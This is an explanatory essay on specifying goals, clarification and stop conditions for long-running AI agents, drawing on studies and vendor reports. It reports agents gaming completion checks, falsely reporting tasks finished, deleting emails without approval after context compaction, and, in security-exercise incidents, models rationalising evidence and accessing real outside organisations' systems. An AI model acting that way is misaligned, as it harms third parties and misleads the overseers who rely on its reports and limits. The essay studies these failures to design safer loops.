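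A check should keep "blocked" and "uncertain" separate from "false". *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a program that traces the numbers in AI-written papers back to the experiments that produced them. Most of the claims the program could not certify were traceable. The check should also record the reason for a block, because some blocks might be fixable, for example by emailing a paper's authors for missing code. *PaperDoctor* (2026) turned the experimental claims in 40 papers into plans for reproducing them, and judged 82% of the plans blocked at first. Missing code or model weights were the largest cause, at 33.1% of blocked plans. In the natural sciences, 46.2% of the blocked plans depended on laboratory work that an agent on a computer can't do.

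The labels give the goal a yes-or-no condition: the work is complete when every headline claim has an entry with a label and evidence. An agent could quickly meet that condition by marking every claim "blocked". OpenAI's wording guards against this by telling Codex to attempt every headline result, and the goal could also require each blocked entry to name the missing item. Each number should also point to the run that produced it. In the *Beyond fabrication* study, most unsupported numbers were real values that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run, so checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files would accept almost all of them.

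"Approximate" is the label most open to abuse, because any two numbers are approximately equal if the tolerance is wide enough. To avoid this, Salunkhe and colleagues choose one result per paper in advance and fix the experimental set-up, the score a run must reach and a computing budget. They choose the experiment that needs the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim. For a paper on adapting image-recognition models, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, within a stated tolerance. A separate language model grades the run from its logs and outputs, treats the agent's report as unverified and gives zero for a number copied from the paper.

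This gives a vague job a pass-or-fail result, and most runs fail. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers with released code, data and trained models. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code.

A single verdict leaves out a lot of useful work, though. Among the papers that required training, the agent with the 27% rate reached at least a partial result on 67%. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across 93 reproduction tasks in 12 research areas, where the best agent earned 59% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. One fixed number is better for comparing agents or deciding about a single claim, but OpenAI's labels are more useful for deciding how far to trust a whole paper.

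### Too narrow to fix, too broad to audit

A goal can be easy to check and still prevent the right repair. OpenAI warns that "Fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the real fault is in other software the checkout depends on. The developer has already assumed where the fault is, and the agent may work around it in the checkout code. "Improve the whole system" allows any repair but gives an evaluator nothing to inspect. To specify the result without assuming the cause, OpenAI prefers to ask for the whole checkout test suite to pass on the current branch, with no change to how the public interface behaves.

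Bercovich's rule is to be "as broad as possible and as specific as necessary". If the wording allows several reasonable solutions, the checker has to accept them all unless the author tightens the wording, which is usually easier. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that a sentence is probably too detailed if it names a library or a data structure, and at about the right level if it names only inputs, outputs and conditions. It also suggests limiting a specification to 1,500 words, or 15 minutes' reading. Long specifications are risky partly because people don't check them. Bercovich observes that a full page of precise requirements is usually AI-generated and that nobody has audited the specifics, so the requirements can be precise and still wrong.

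To avoid errors of that kind, an engineer at Anthropic kept technical detail out of the plans in a system that builds whole applications. A planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a second agent writes the code and a third tests it. The engineer told the planner to be ambitious about scope but to describe only the product and its high-level design, because a mistake in a technical detail would spread into everything built on it. The other agents worked out how to build what the planner specified.

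The coding and testing agents made the specification checkable by agreeing in writing, before each stage of work, on what "done" would mean for that stage. A one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games became a specification of 16 features in ten stages, and the agreement for the third stage, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. The agents worked out these details late, when they knew more about what they were building.

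The resulting game maker worked, while a single agent given the same request produced a game that didn't respond to the player's controls. But the larger system cost more than 20 times as much and differed in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the planner's restraint contributed. A planner also adds features the person didn't ask for. This one added sound effects, shareable links and an AI level designer, although the engineer had told it to look for places to add AI. An application can meet all 27 criteria and still be the wrong product, as Dex found with the productivity app whose specifications nobody read.

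### What happened when Trail of Bits looked for bugs

The most detailed account of goals in practice is *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*, by the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm's engineers used Codex's goals heavily while working with OpenAI to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. They judged "find bugs in [X]" to be among the worst goals they saw. Codex could not determine when it was done, so it kept running and reported flaws with no practical consequences.

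The engineers also made the opposite mistake. They gave Codex the exact root cause of a known bug and asked for variants, and it found none. When they instead described the general class of bug in one sentence, Codex found many. The firm reported nine of them, and the software's maintainers had already fixed three when it published the account. This is a single comparison by a company working with the seller of the tool, so it doesn't establish how much detail is best. But it is plausible that the first prompt was too specific, since an exact cause may occur only once in a codebase.

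Trail of Bits advises spending as many words as necessary on the outcome and almost none on the method. For example, someone who wants Codex to use fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with malformed input until something breaks, should write only "use fuzzing". In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the firm describes a model that was given a narrow goal and no instructions about method. Instead of reading the source code of a heavily reviewed library, the model built a fuzzing laboratory in under a day. The firm estimated that this would have taken one of its specialists two to three weeks.

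One of the firm's published goals asks for a precise outcome. Codex must find exactly one previously unreported flaw that would let a remote attacker run code through the standard client for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. It must reject any finding that assumes the attacker already controls the user's machine, search for duplicates and produce a safe demonstration. The goal does not strictly follow the advice, since it also lists eight kinds of code to examine first. Codex wrote it from an engineer's short request, and the firm now asks Codex to look for ways a model could satisfy each draft with little effort and to close those loopholes before the run. Some loopholes can't be closed by wording alone. Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when the engineers explicitly asked it to read everything, so they built a tool that records which lines it has read.

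The firm also writes into its goals that "no bugs found" doesn't count as done. This rule helps when an agent tends to give up early, but "no bugs found" may be the correct answer for code that experts have searched for years. A goal with this rule therefore needs a budget and a strict check on reported bugs. In the firm's search of the Rust compiler, two different models had to approve each finding before a person reviewed it.

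Codex also did worse when one goal combined two aims. While looking for bugs in zlib, a compression library, it kept returning to the code it had examined first. The engineers then required it to cover more of the code, but it pursued coverage and became worse at finding bugs. They solved this by asking Codex to pick the five most promising areas, giving each area its own session, and leaving one more session free to look anywhere else.

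The latency goal also has two requirements, but the correctness tests already pass when the run begins, so the agent only has to avoid breaking them. A developer who wants both a faster checkout and lower memory use could do the same with two runs. The first would reduce latency without raising memory use above its current level, and the second would reduce memory use while keeping latency under 120 ms.

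## What should an agent do when its instructions leave something out?

Even a goal with all six parts OpenAI recommends will leave something out. Lawyers and economists studied this problem long before programmers did, because a contract also describes in writing what one party should do for another. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses that work to argue that gaps in an AI system's objective are routine and largely unavoidable.

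The ideal in this literature is a complete contingent contract, which sets out the reward for every possible action in every possible state of the world, but nobody can write one. Even an agreement as specific as delivering 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. The parties can't think of everything, and a clause they do think of may cost more to write than it is worth, or depend on facts that no court could check. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and renegotiate.

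Human contracts work despite their gaps because people share norms that fill them. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase is in its path. If the reward includes no penalty for breaking vases, the robot knocks it over. A person with the same contract would walk around the vase, knowing that a court or an employer would treat "don't break things" as an implied term. The right choice also depends on the circumstances, since nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing down all the norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract, and conjecture that an aligned system must be able to consult norms outside its own objective.

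They were writing about reward functions, and a current language model would probably go around the vase, because it has learned a good deal about vases from human writing. But norms can't supply facts that only the person giving the instructions knows. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes 30 actions to build a table for a quarterly report, then discovers that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

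Someone has to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Aghion and Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to put a decision into effect. When an agent decides what "quarterly" means at two in the morning, it has real authority even though the developer still has formal authority.

### What each option costs overnight

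The agent can try to infer the missing instruction. If last quarter's report is in the same folder, opening it takes one action and probably shows what is missing. Inference is usually the best option when such evidence exists, although an agent can treat a weak clue as conclusive.

An agent can make an assumption and record it. For example, if its instructions don't say which kind of quarter to use, it can choose fiscal quarters and state that choice at the top of the report, where the person is more likely to read it than in the middle of a long transcript. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a similar recommendation from OpenAI for a model helping a person compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. A recorded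 assumption is easy to change later if that means regenerating one table, but hard to change if six hours of analysis depend on it.

Asking gets the most reliable answer, but there may be nobody available to answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking. A question interrupts the user, it delays the work until they reply, and they lose confidence in an agent that asks too much. Finally, the agent can refuse, either by stopping altogether or by leaving out the part it can't do safely, but then that work doesn't get done.

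Whether the agent should ask or guess can depend on the time of day. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the department wants fiscal quarters, and a wrong guess would take three hours to redo. Guessing then adds an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 hours of rework. At 5 p.m., with the developer still at the desk, asking takes a minute or two, so the agent should ask. At midnight, asking could hold up the work for eight hours, so the agent should guess and record the guess. If the next step is to email the figures to shareholders, rework can't undo a mistake, so the agent should prepare the email but not send it.

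### Removing information on purpose

Pu and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, measured how much missing information hurts by taking tasks with complete instructions and deleting details. They sorted the details into four kinds:

- the goal, such as what file to produce
- constraints, such as which customers count as "top" customers
- inputs, such as where the data is
- context, such as what a piece of company jargon means

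A language model picks out the details that someone could remove from a task and scores each from 0 to 1 for criticality (how badly a wrong value would damage the result) and for guessability (how easily an agent could recover it). The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). An exact output filename might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent has no way to discover it. An equally critical input file might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could find it in a folder listing.

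These scores are only a model's guesses. One altered task no longer tells the agent to calculate each employee's earnings, but it still asks for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column, so an agent might well infer the missing step. The researchers therefore ran agents on every altered task. They classed the missing detail as outcome-critical if all attempts failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably filled the gap. They also discarded changes that created a different valid task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

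This left 285 altered tasks from three benchmarks. The agents attempted each task three times with the information missing, and three times with a tool that let them question a simulated user who knew the original instructions. The table gives the average share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, agent can ask |
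| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Atlas (work with many outside tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of the drop partly reflects the fixed mix of critical, divergent and benign gaps that the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary instructions fail. The figures also overstate how well the agents would do in ordinary use, because they count the best of three attempts, and someone who leaves an agent running overnight usually gets only one. On the outcome-critical part of MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 14%, and recovered to 70% when it could ask questions. With benign gaps, it still succeeded 90% of the time without asking anything.

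The models differed a lot in how readily they asked questions. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A model that graded the questions judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the runs where it asked something. These models are about a year old, so their successors may well ask better questions.

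A vague instruction can be worse than one that leaves a detail out. In a test on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when the researchers deleted a detail, and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice a missing detail, but tends to pick a file confidently when the instructions say "the file". A developer who hasn't decided on something is probably better off writing "not decided yet".

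The instructions can also indicate how disruptive a question would be to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 attempts when it was told that the user was waiting to answer, and its partial-credit score rose by 25.6 points. When it was told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked fewer than half as many questions (124) and still gained 16.7 points, about two-thirds as much.

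### When the answer comes too late

The simulated user in that experiment always replied, but the agents still had to ask at the right time. Gulati and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured the effect of timing separately. For 84 of the altered tasks, they first counted how many actions each agent needed with full instructions. Then they inserted the missing detail 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through that number of actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment measured how much the detail helped at each point, whether or not the agent would have asked for it.

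The experiment took more than 6,000 runs on four models. The table shows success rates on two of the three benchmarks, again counting the best of three attempts.

| Missing detail | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given in the instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
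| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, while clarifying an input keeps its value until about 50%. The claim about goals fits the MCP-Atlas results well, but those runs take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. On software repair, clarifying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. On the office tasks, the timing of goal information made no clear difference, probably because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. The evidence for the 50% figure is also weak, since the benefit of clarifying an input at that point on MCP-Atlas was only three percentage points. Each row of the table covers between 18 and 28 combinations of task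 and model, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

The explanation for the decline is more convincing than the exact percentages. Gulati and colleagues define commitment, C(t), as the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing detail. If V(0) is the value of having the answer at the start, its value at time t is at most

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

If 60% of the actions so far depended on the wrong file format, for example, the answer is now worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. In one task the user wanted data exported as CSV for a spreadsheet, but all three models chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three had to throw away three to five actions. When it came 90% of the way through, all three had already finished the job in the wrong format. The formula assumes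 the agent can't undo earlier actions, but a programmer can often rewrite a function late in the job. That may be why late answers were still useful in software repair.

Models don't ask for missing information early when they choose the timing themselves. In 300 further sessions of office work, the prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

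A specification for an overnight run should invite questions before the developer goes home. The agent could spend its first turn opening every file and system that the goal mentions, since many missing inputs only become obvious when it tries to use them, and then send all its questions together. That first exchange should also cover rules about the output. In one budget task, agents learned halfway through that every figure had to be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors while converting the work they had already done.

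After that exchange, the agent can record its assumptions about reversible details and carry on. The specification should name the few decisions where the agent must wait for an answer, such as anything that deletes data or sends it outside the company. The loop should also accept messages during the run, because a developer who remembers the fiscal quarters overnight may still be able to save some of the work.

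### Unstated limits and false premises

An agent usually fails at its task when its instructions leave out a filename, but a missing limit can let it harm someone else while it tries to succeed. Instructions can also contain false statements. Four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 involved both missing limits and false statements.

The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice system. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems were part of the exercise. In runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, the models gained access to real systems belonging to outside organisations.

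An agent that meets evidence against its instructions should doubt the instructions. Some of these models explained the evidence away instead. One spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided it was a replica. While testing, it treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet 31% of the time. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time and without the task, they did so 66% of the time. Anthropic had said in July that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

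Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the network allowed the connection and the name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. Anthropic replayed this part of the run, both unchanged and with small changes. The model acted against the real system in about 69% of the unchanged replays, and in about 67% when it also saw a record showing that the company was years old. A notice on the system saying access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in almost all of those replays the model only read from the system without changing anything. An explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced the rate to zero.

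So one sentence about authorisation did what more evidence about reality could not, at least for this model. The model rarely raised the question itself, doing so in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A goal could make use of this by requiring the agent to name the instruction that permits it to use any system not on a list. (Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was harder to stop. It stood down only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.)

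In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It identified the problem and tried to end the task, but another configuration error made the command fail. It tried to stop seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other ways to proceed and broke into outside systems. The run ended only when it had used up its token budget. An instruction to stop when blocked is useful only if the harness gives the agent a working way to stop.

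Training can also make an agent less likely to ask questions or stop. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on some impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, which is understandable because an agent that asks fewer questions is more pleasant to work with when it guesses correctly. Anthropic released that version. It now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake, although it has not found a single root cause for the model's behaviour.

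These runs were unusual because the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But when it simulated ordinary software and data work that no agent could finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. That is a large improvement, though a model may behave better or worse when it can tell it is being tested.

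### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI addressed several of these problems in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against both following instructions only literally, which is no help in cases nobody anticipated, and privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which takes the decision away from them.

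In one of the Spec's new examples, a user asks the model to find a nearby restaurant and order chicken pad thai for under $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. Under the Spec, the model should ask before ordering whether to add a note about the allergy. It would be wrong to order without mentioning the allergy or to add the note without asking. thezvi thinks the example is badly chosen, because pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with that allergy would be unlikely to ask for it. The example also assumes that the user is available to reply. If an agent is ordering lunch for a meeting while everyone is on a plane, it has to choose one of the two "wrong" answers or order nothing, and adding the note is clearly safer than leaving the allergy out.

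The Spec also has a rule that closely matches the incidents in Anthropic's assessment. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or the instructions describe it as one. thezvi objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. That seems right, since an agent could regard breaking into the wrong company as the task itself. Another new rule forbids a model from getting around a restriction indirectly, for example by delegating the forbidden step.

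Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. This requirement is easier to apply than a request for good judgment, and easier for an evaluator to check. It would have covered a model that had an explicit list of permitted systems and could not finish its task using only those. It helps less where nobody has written a rule. Opus 4.7 had no such list, so it could attack a real company without working around any instruction.

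OpenAI's approach covers more of the cases that instructions leave out, but it relies on the model's judgment, which failed when the models reasoned their way past the evidence. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A developer can make either approach easier to follow by supplying the missing rule: "Use only the systems listed here. If you can't finish with them, stop and report what is missing."

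## How does a loop decide whether to continue, stop or report failure?

An instruction to stop and report what is missing works only if the loop can record that outcome. The simplest loops have two outcomes, "continue" and "done", which leaves no place for a report that the agent is stuck. A more complete loop looks like this:

```
repeat:
    if a person or a crash interrupts the run:       leave as INTERRUPTED
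    if the budget is used up:                        leave as OUT OF BUDGET

    the agent acts for one turn
    collect evidence (test results, changed files, errors)
    compare the evidence with the goal

    if the goal is met:                              leave as MET
    if no permitted action could ever meet it:       leave as IMPOSSIBLE
    if it needs something the agent cannot get:      leave as BLOCKED
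    otherwise: tell the agent what is missing
```

The loop evaluates each turn before it checks the budget again, so a goal that the agent meets on its last permitted turn still counts as met.

The four unsuccessful exits need different responses. Suppose the agent is trying to get checkout latency below 120 ms, but every checkout waits 150 ms for a payment company's server. If the agent may edit only the checkout service, the goal is impossible and the developer has to change the goal. If the benchmark needs a password that has expired, the agent is blocked and the developer only has to supply a new one. An agent that runs out of budget may have been one turn away from success, so the developer might allow another 20 turns. An interrupted run can usually resume where it stopped.

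*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar list and counts only reaching the goal as success. It adds an exit for lack of progress, such as when the agent's last three outputs are identical. The loop then saves its state and hands control to a person or a supervising program.

### What goes wrong when a loop merges its exits

If a loop can end only when the agent reports "done", an agent that can't continue has to report "done" even if it hasn't met the goal. A script that deploys the checkout code whenever the loop ends will then deploy a version that still takes 135 ms.

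Many agent frameworks use a signal from the model to help decide when to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives an example from a simulated telecom support task that required an internet speed of at least 200 Mbps. The model called `done()` when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the harness ended the run.

In a second test, the researchers gave models partly completed tasks and asked them to report one of four stages: waiting for information, ready to act, partly done or finished. Models falsely reported "finished" 6.2% of the time. When the researchers withdrew a tool the model needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, the rate rose to 64.4%, although the step was still undone. None of the four labels meant "blocked" or "handed over". The researchers did not test whether adding such a label would help, so its absence may not be the whole cause.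 But many models clearly reported "finished" when they had nothing left to do themselves.

A harness can make the same mistake by treating the end of a turn as the end of the job. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model Qwen3.7-max was assigned a research project. After 65 seconds it had produced a hypothesis and a way to test it. It then wrote "Ready for your next instruction" and ended its turn without running an experiment. The run scored zero. A loop with an outer evaluator would have treated this as a first turn and continued.

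Some frameworks treat reaching a budget limit as an error, which keeps it separate from success. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), OpenAI's toolkit for building agents raises an error called `MaxTurnsExceeded` when a run reaches its turn limit. A deployment script would treat that run as finished only if someone had written it to ignore the error.

The evaluator can also fail, so the loop needs a rule for that. In the open-source agent OpenHands, a second model judges whether the goal is complete. If the harness can't read the judge's reply, it treats the goal as incomplete and the agent continues. This may waste a turn, but it avoids accepting unchecked work. OpenHands also has a hard limit on rounds, and its final result records whether the loop finished or hit that limit.

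### How three products do it

With **Codex goals**, the model doing the work makes the final decision, but it must audit the work first. Codex saves the goal with the current thread, along with the commands it has run and the changes it has made. When a turn ends, Codex starts another only if the goal is active, some budget remains and the thread is idle. It handles any waiting user message or other pending work first.

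The next turn begins with a prompt that repeats the objective and requires an audit before the model can mark the objective complete. According to *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, the model turns the objective into concrete deliverables, lists the evidence for each requirement, inspects the actual files and test output, and checks that nothing is missing. Passing tests are not enough if the objective also asks for something the tests don't cover.

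The audit is still an instruction to a model, so its reliability depends on how well the model follows it. The harness controls some other transitions more firmly. According to erbanku's *Codex /goal Implementation*, the model can create a goal and mark it complete but can't pause or resume it.

OpenAI says that Codex also suppresses the next automatic continuation if the model answers a continuation prompt without calling a tool, because the model would otherwise keep writing short status messages at the user's expense. When the budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and identify the next useful step. OpenAI states that this does not count as completing the objective.

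Since version 0.133.0, according to *Goal Mode* (2026), a paused Codex goal stays paused when the user reopens the session, so an expensive run doesn't restart by accident. The same guide lists an "unmet" state, for goals with an external obstacle, that OpenAI's own description does not include. In May, a goal set while Codex was in planning mode looked active and its clock ran, although Codex wasn't working on it.

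With Claude Code's /goal command, a small second model reads the transcript after each turn and returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason. Claude Code records a met goal as achieved and an impossible one as failed.

Claude Code skips the evaluation if a background command or helper agent is still running, because the evidence isn't ready. After 30 minutes, it prompts the agent to check whether the background work is stuck. It can do this up to three times in an idle session, then it waits for the user. Versions before 2.1.246 had no cap. If the agent goes several turns without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and prints a warning, but keeps the goal.

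Anthropic treats technical failures separately and distinguishes errors that the user must fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, from those that may pass, such as an overloaded server. For the first kind, the system clears the goal and reports the cause. For the second, recent versions retry three times and then pause.

The Claude Code manual recommends limiting a run by adding a clause to the goal's condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns". Read literally, the condition "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns" is true on turn 20 even if every test fails, so the evaluator could return "met" and Claude Code would record the goal as achieved. The manual does not specify which verdict applies when a run reaches its limit. Any job that starts when a goal succeeds should therefore run the tests itself.

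**Managed Agents outcomes** are for agents that Anthropic hosts for other companies' software. The developer sends a description of the result, such as a financial model of Costco, and a rubric, such as criteria for the model's revenue projections and discount rate. When the agent has produced its files, a separate grader scores them against each criterion. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains that the grader has its own context window so that the agent's choices don't influence it. If the files fall short, the agent receives the grader's explanation and revises them.

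The number of rounds is limited to 3 by default and 20 at most. When the loop reaches its limit, the agent gets one final turn to acknowledge the result. That turn is not graded, so the developer should be wary of any changes the agent makes in it.

The three designs record the exits from the general loop quite differently:

| Exit | Codex goals | Claude Code /goal | Managed Agents outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
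| Met | Complete | Achieved | Satisfied |
| Blocked | A report to the user; "unmet" in one guide | No verdict of its own | No result of its own |
| Impossible | No separate state | Failed | Failed, when the rubric doesn't fit the task |
| Out of budget | Budget-limited | Depends on the wording of the condition | Maximum iterations reached |
| Interrupted | Paused | Goal cleared, paused or still set | Interrupted |

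Of the outcomes in the table, the three products handle "Blocked" least well. All three can stop on a blocked task, but a developer using Claude Code or Managed Agents would have to read the explanation to learn that the agent needed something.

### The latency goal over four turns

The checkout goal from OpenAI's guide shows why the verdict depends on more than the latest measurement. Suppose the run starts at 180 ms and goes as follows.

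| Turn | Evidence | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 135 ms, tests pass | Not yet met, so continue |
| 2 | 112 ms, three tests fail | Not yet met, so continue |
| 3 | Tests pass, benchmark won't start | Blocked, so stop and report |
| 4 | 118 ms, tests pass | Met |

After the first turn, the agent has removed 45 of the required 60 ms. This is good progress, but the condition is not met until all 60 ms are gone. A useful reason for continuing would include the remaining 15 ms gap and the slowest step in the checkout.

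In the second turn, the agent stores stock levels in memory instead of looking them up each time. Latency drops to 112 ms, but customers can now buy items that have sold out, and three tests fail. The loop should send the names of those tests back to the agent, and it should not keep this version just because it is the fastest so far.

The third turn is the easiest to get wrong. The agent repairs the stock check and all the tests pass, but the benchmark's database has gone down. The transcript contains a latency below 120 ms and passing results for all the tests, so an evaluator that looks for each requirement separately will find both. But the two results come from different versions of the code, and nobody knows how fast the repaired version is. If the agent has permission to restart the database, it should try that first. Otherwise it should report that the database is down and that the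 current version still needs a benchmark run. The goal isn't impossible, since someone can restart the database in the morning.

Safeguards against empty turns may not catch an agent that retries the benchmark every turn, because each retry uses a tool and both Codex and Claude Code would treat the agent as active. In Managed Agents, the grader might keep asking for revisions until the run reaches its round limit. The result would then give that limit, rather than the database, as the reason for stopping.

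In the fourth turn, after the developer has restarted the database, the benchmark reports 118 ms and the tests pass on the same version, so the goal is met. If the goal required three passing runs in a row, the verdict would still be "not yet met".

A loop can prevent the mistake in turn three by making the agent attach evidence to each claim. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested a loop in which the agent can finish only by submitting a certificate that links every part of its answer to recorded tool results. An ordinary program, not a model, then checks that each result exists, came from a successful tool call and concerns the right item and date. It also recalculates any derived figures. If a check fails, the agent continues. The loop decides separately whether the agent is stuck, because a failed check doesn't show that the agent can't recover.

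Liu started agents from unfinished tasks and compared the certificate loop with an existing one, whose completion check accepts some answers without asking a model. The existing loop stopped with an unsupported answer in 40 of 66 runs, and the certificate loop in none. The certificate loop also completed slightly more tasks with proper support, 97 of 132 against 92, but took about one extra turn per run. The tasks were synthetic questions with known answers, and someone had to list the required evidence for each beforehand. Most overnight jobs are messier, but a simple version of the idea could work for the latency goal, with each figure linked to the version of the code that produced it.

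### Work that outlasts one context window

In a long run, the transcript may no longer fit in the model's context window. The harness can then compact the transcript by replacing the earlier part with a summary, so that the same agent can continue. It can also reset the context by starting a new agent with an empty window and handover notes. Either method can introduce new errors in when the loop stops.

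An agent starting a new session may mistake partial work for a finished project, because it sees working code but has no memory of features that were planned in an earlier session and never started. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of a post by Anthropic, describes later sessions in which the agent saw a partly built application and declared the project finished.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a solution that uses one prompt for the first session and another for all later ones. In the first session, the agent sets up the project and writes a list of features. In each later session, it makes some progress, then updates a progress file for the next session. An agent starting a new session can also read the project's version history, which records every saved change to the code.

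The feature list flags whether each feature passes its tests. According to a summary of a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the team stored the list as JSON because models were less likely to overwrite it. An agent can count the features that don't yet pass instead of judging whether the application looks finished. The flags can be wrong, though, because agents marked some features as complete without testing whether they worked from start to finish.

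Some models started wrapping up before the context window was full. Anthropic called this "context anxiety" and found it strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compaction didn't solve it, because the agent still behaved as if it were near its limit, so the engineers used resets, in which a new agent continued from notes. The notes had to be detailed enough for the new agent to continue the work, and each reset took extra tokens and time.

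The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* went further and described it as gone, which made the resets "dead weight". The engineers could then run one continuous session with automatic compaction. Both models are now about a year old, and the episode is mainly useful as a warning that a rule for one model's weakness can become an unnecessary burden with the next. Developers can find such rules by removing one part of the harness at a time and seeing whether the results get worse.

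#### What summaries leave out

The summary made during compaction may omit part of the goal. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

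Most of the models in that study were fairly small. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested larger ones on long tasks, including rebuilding a program from its documentation. The instructions had three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

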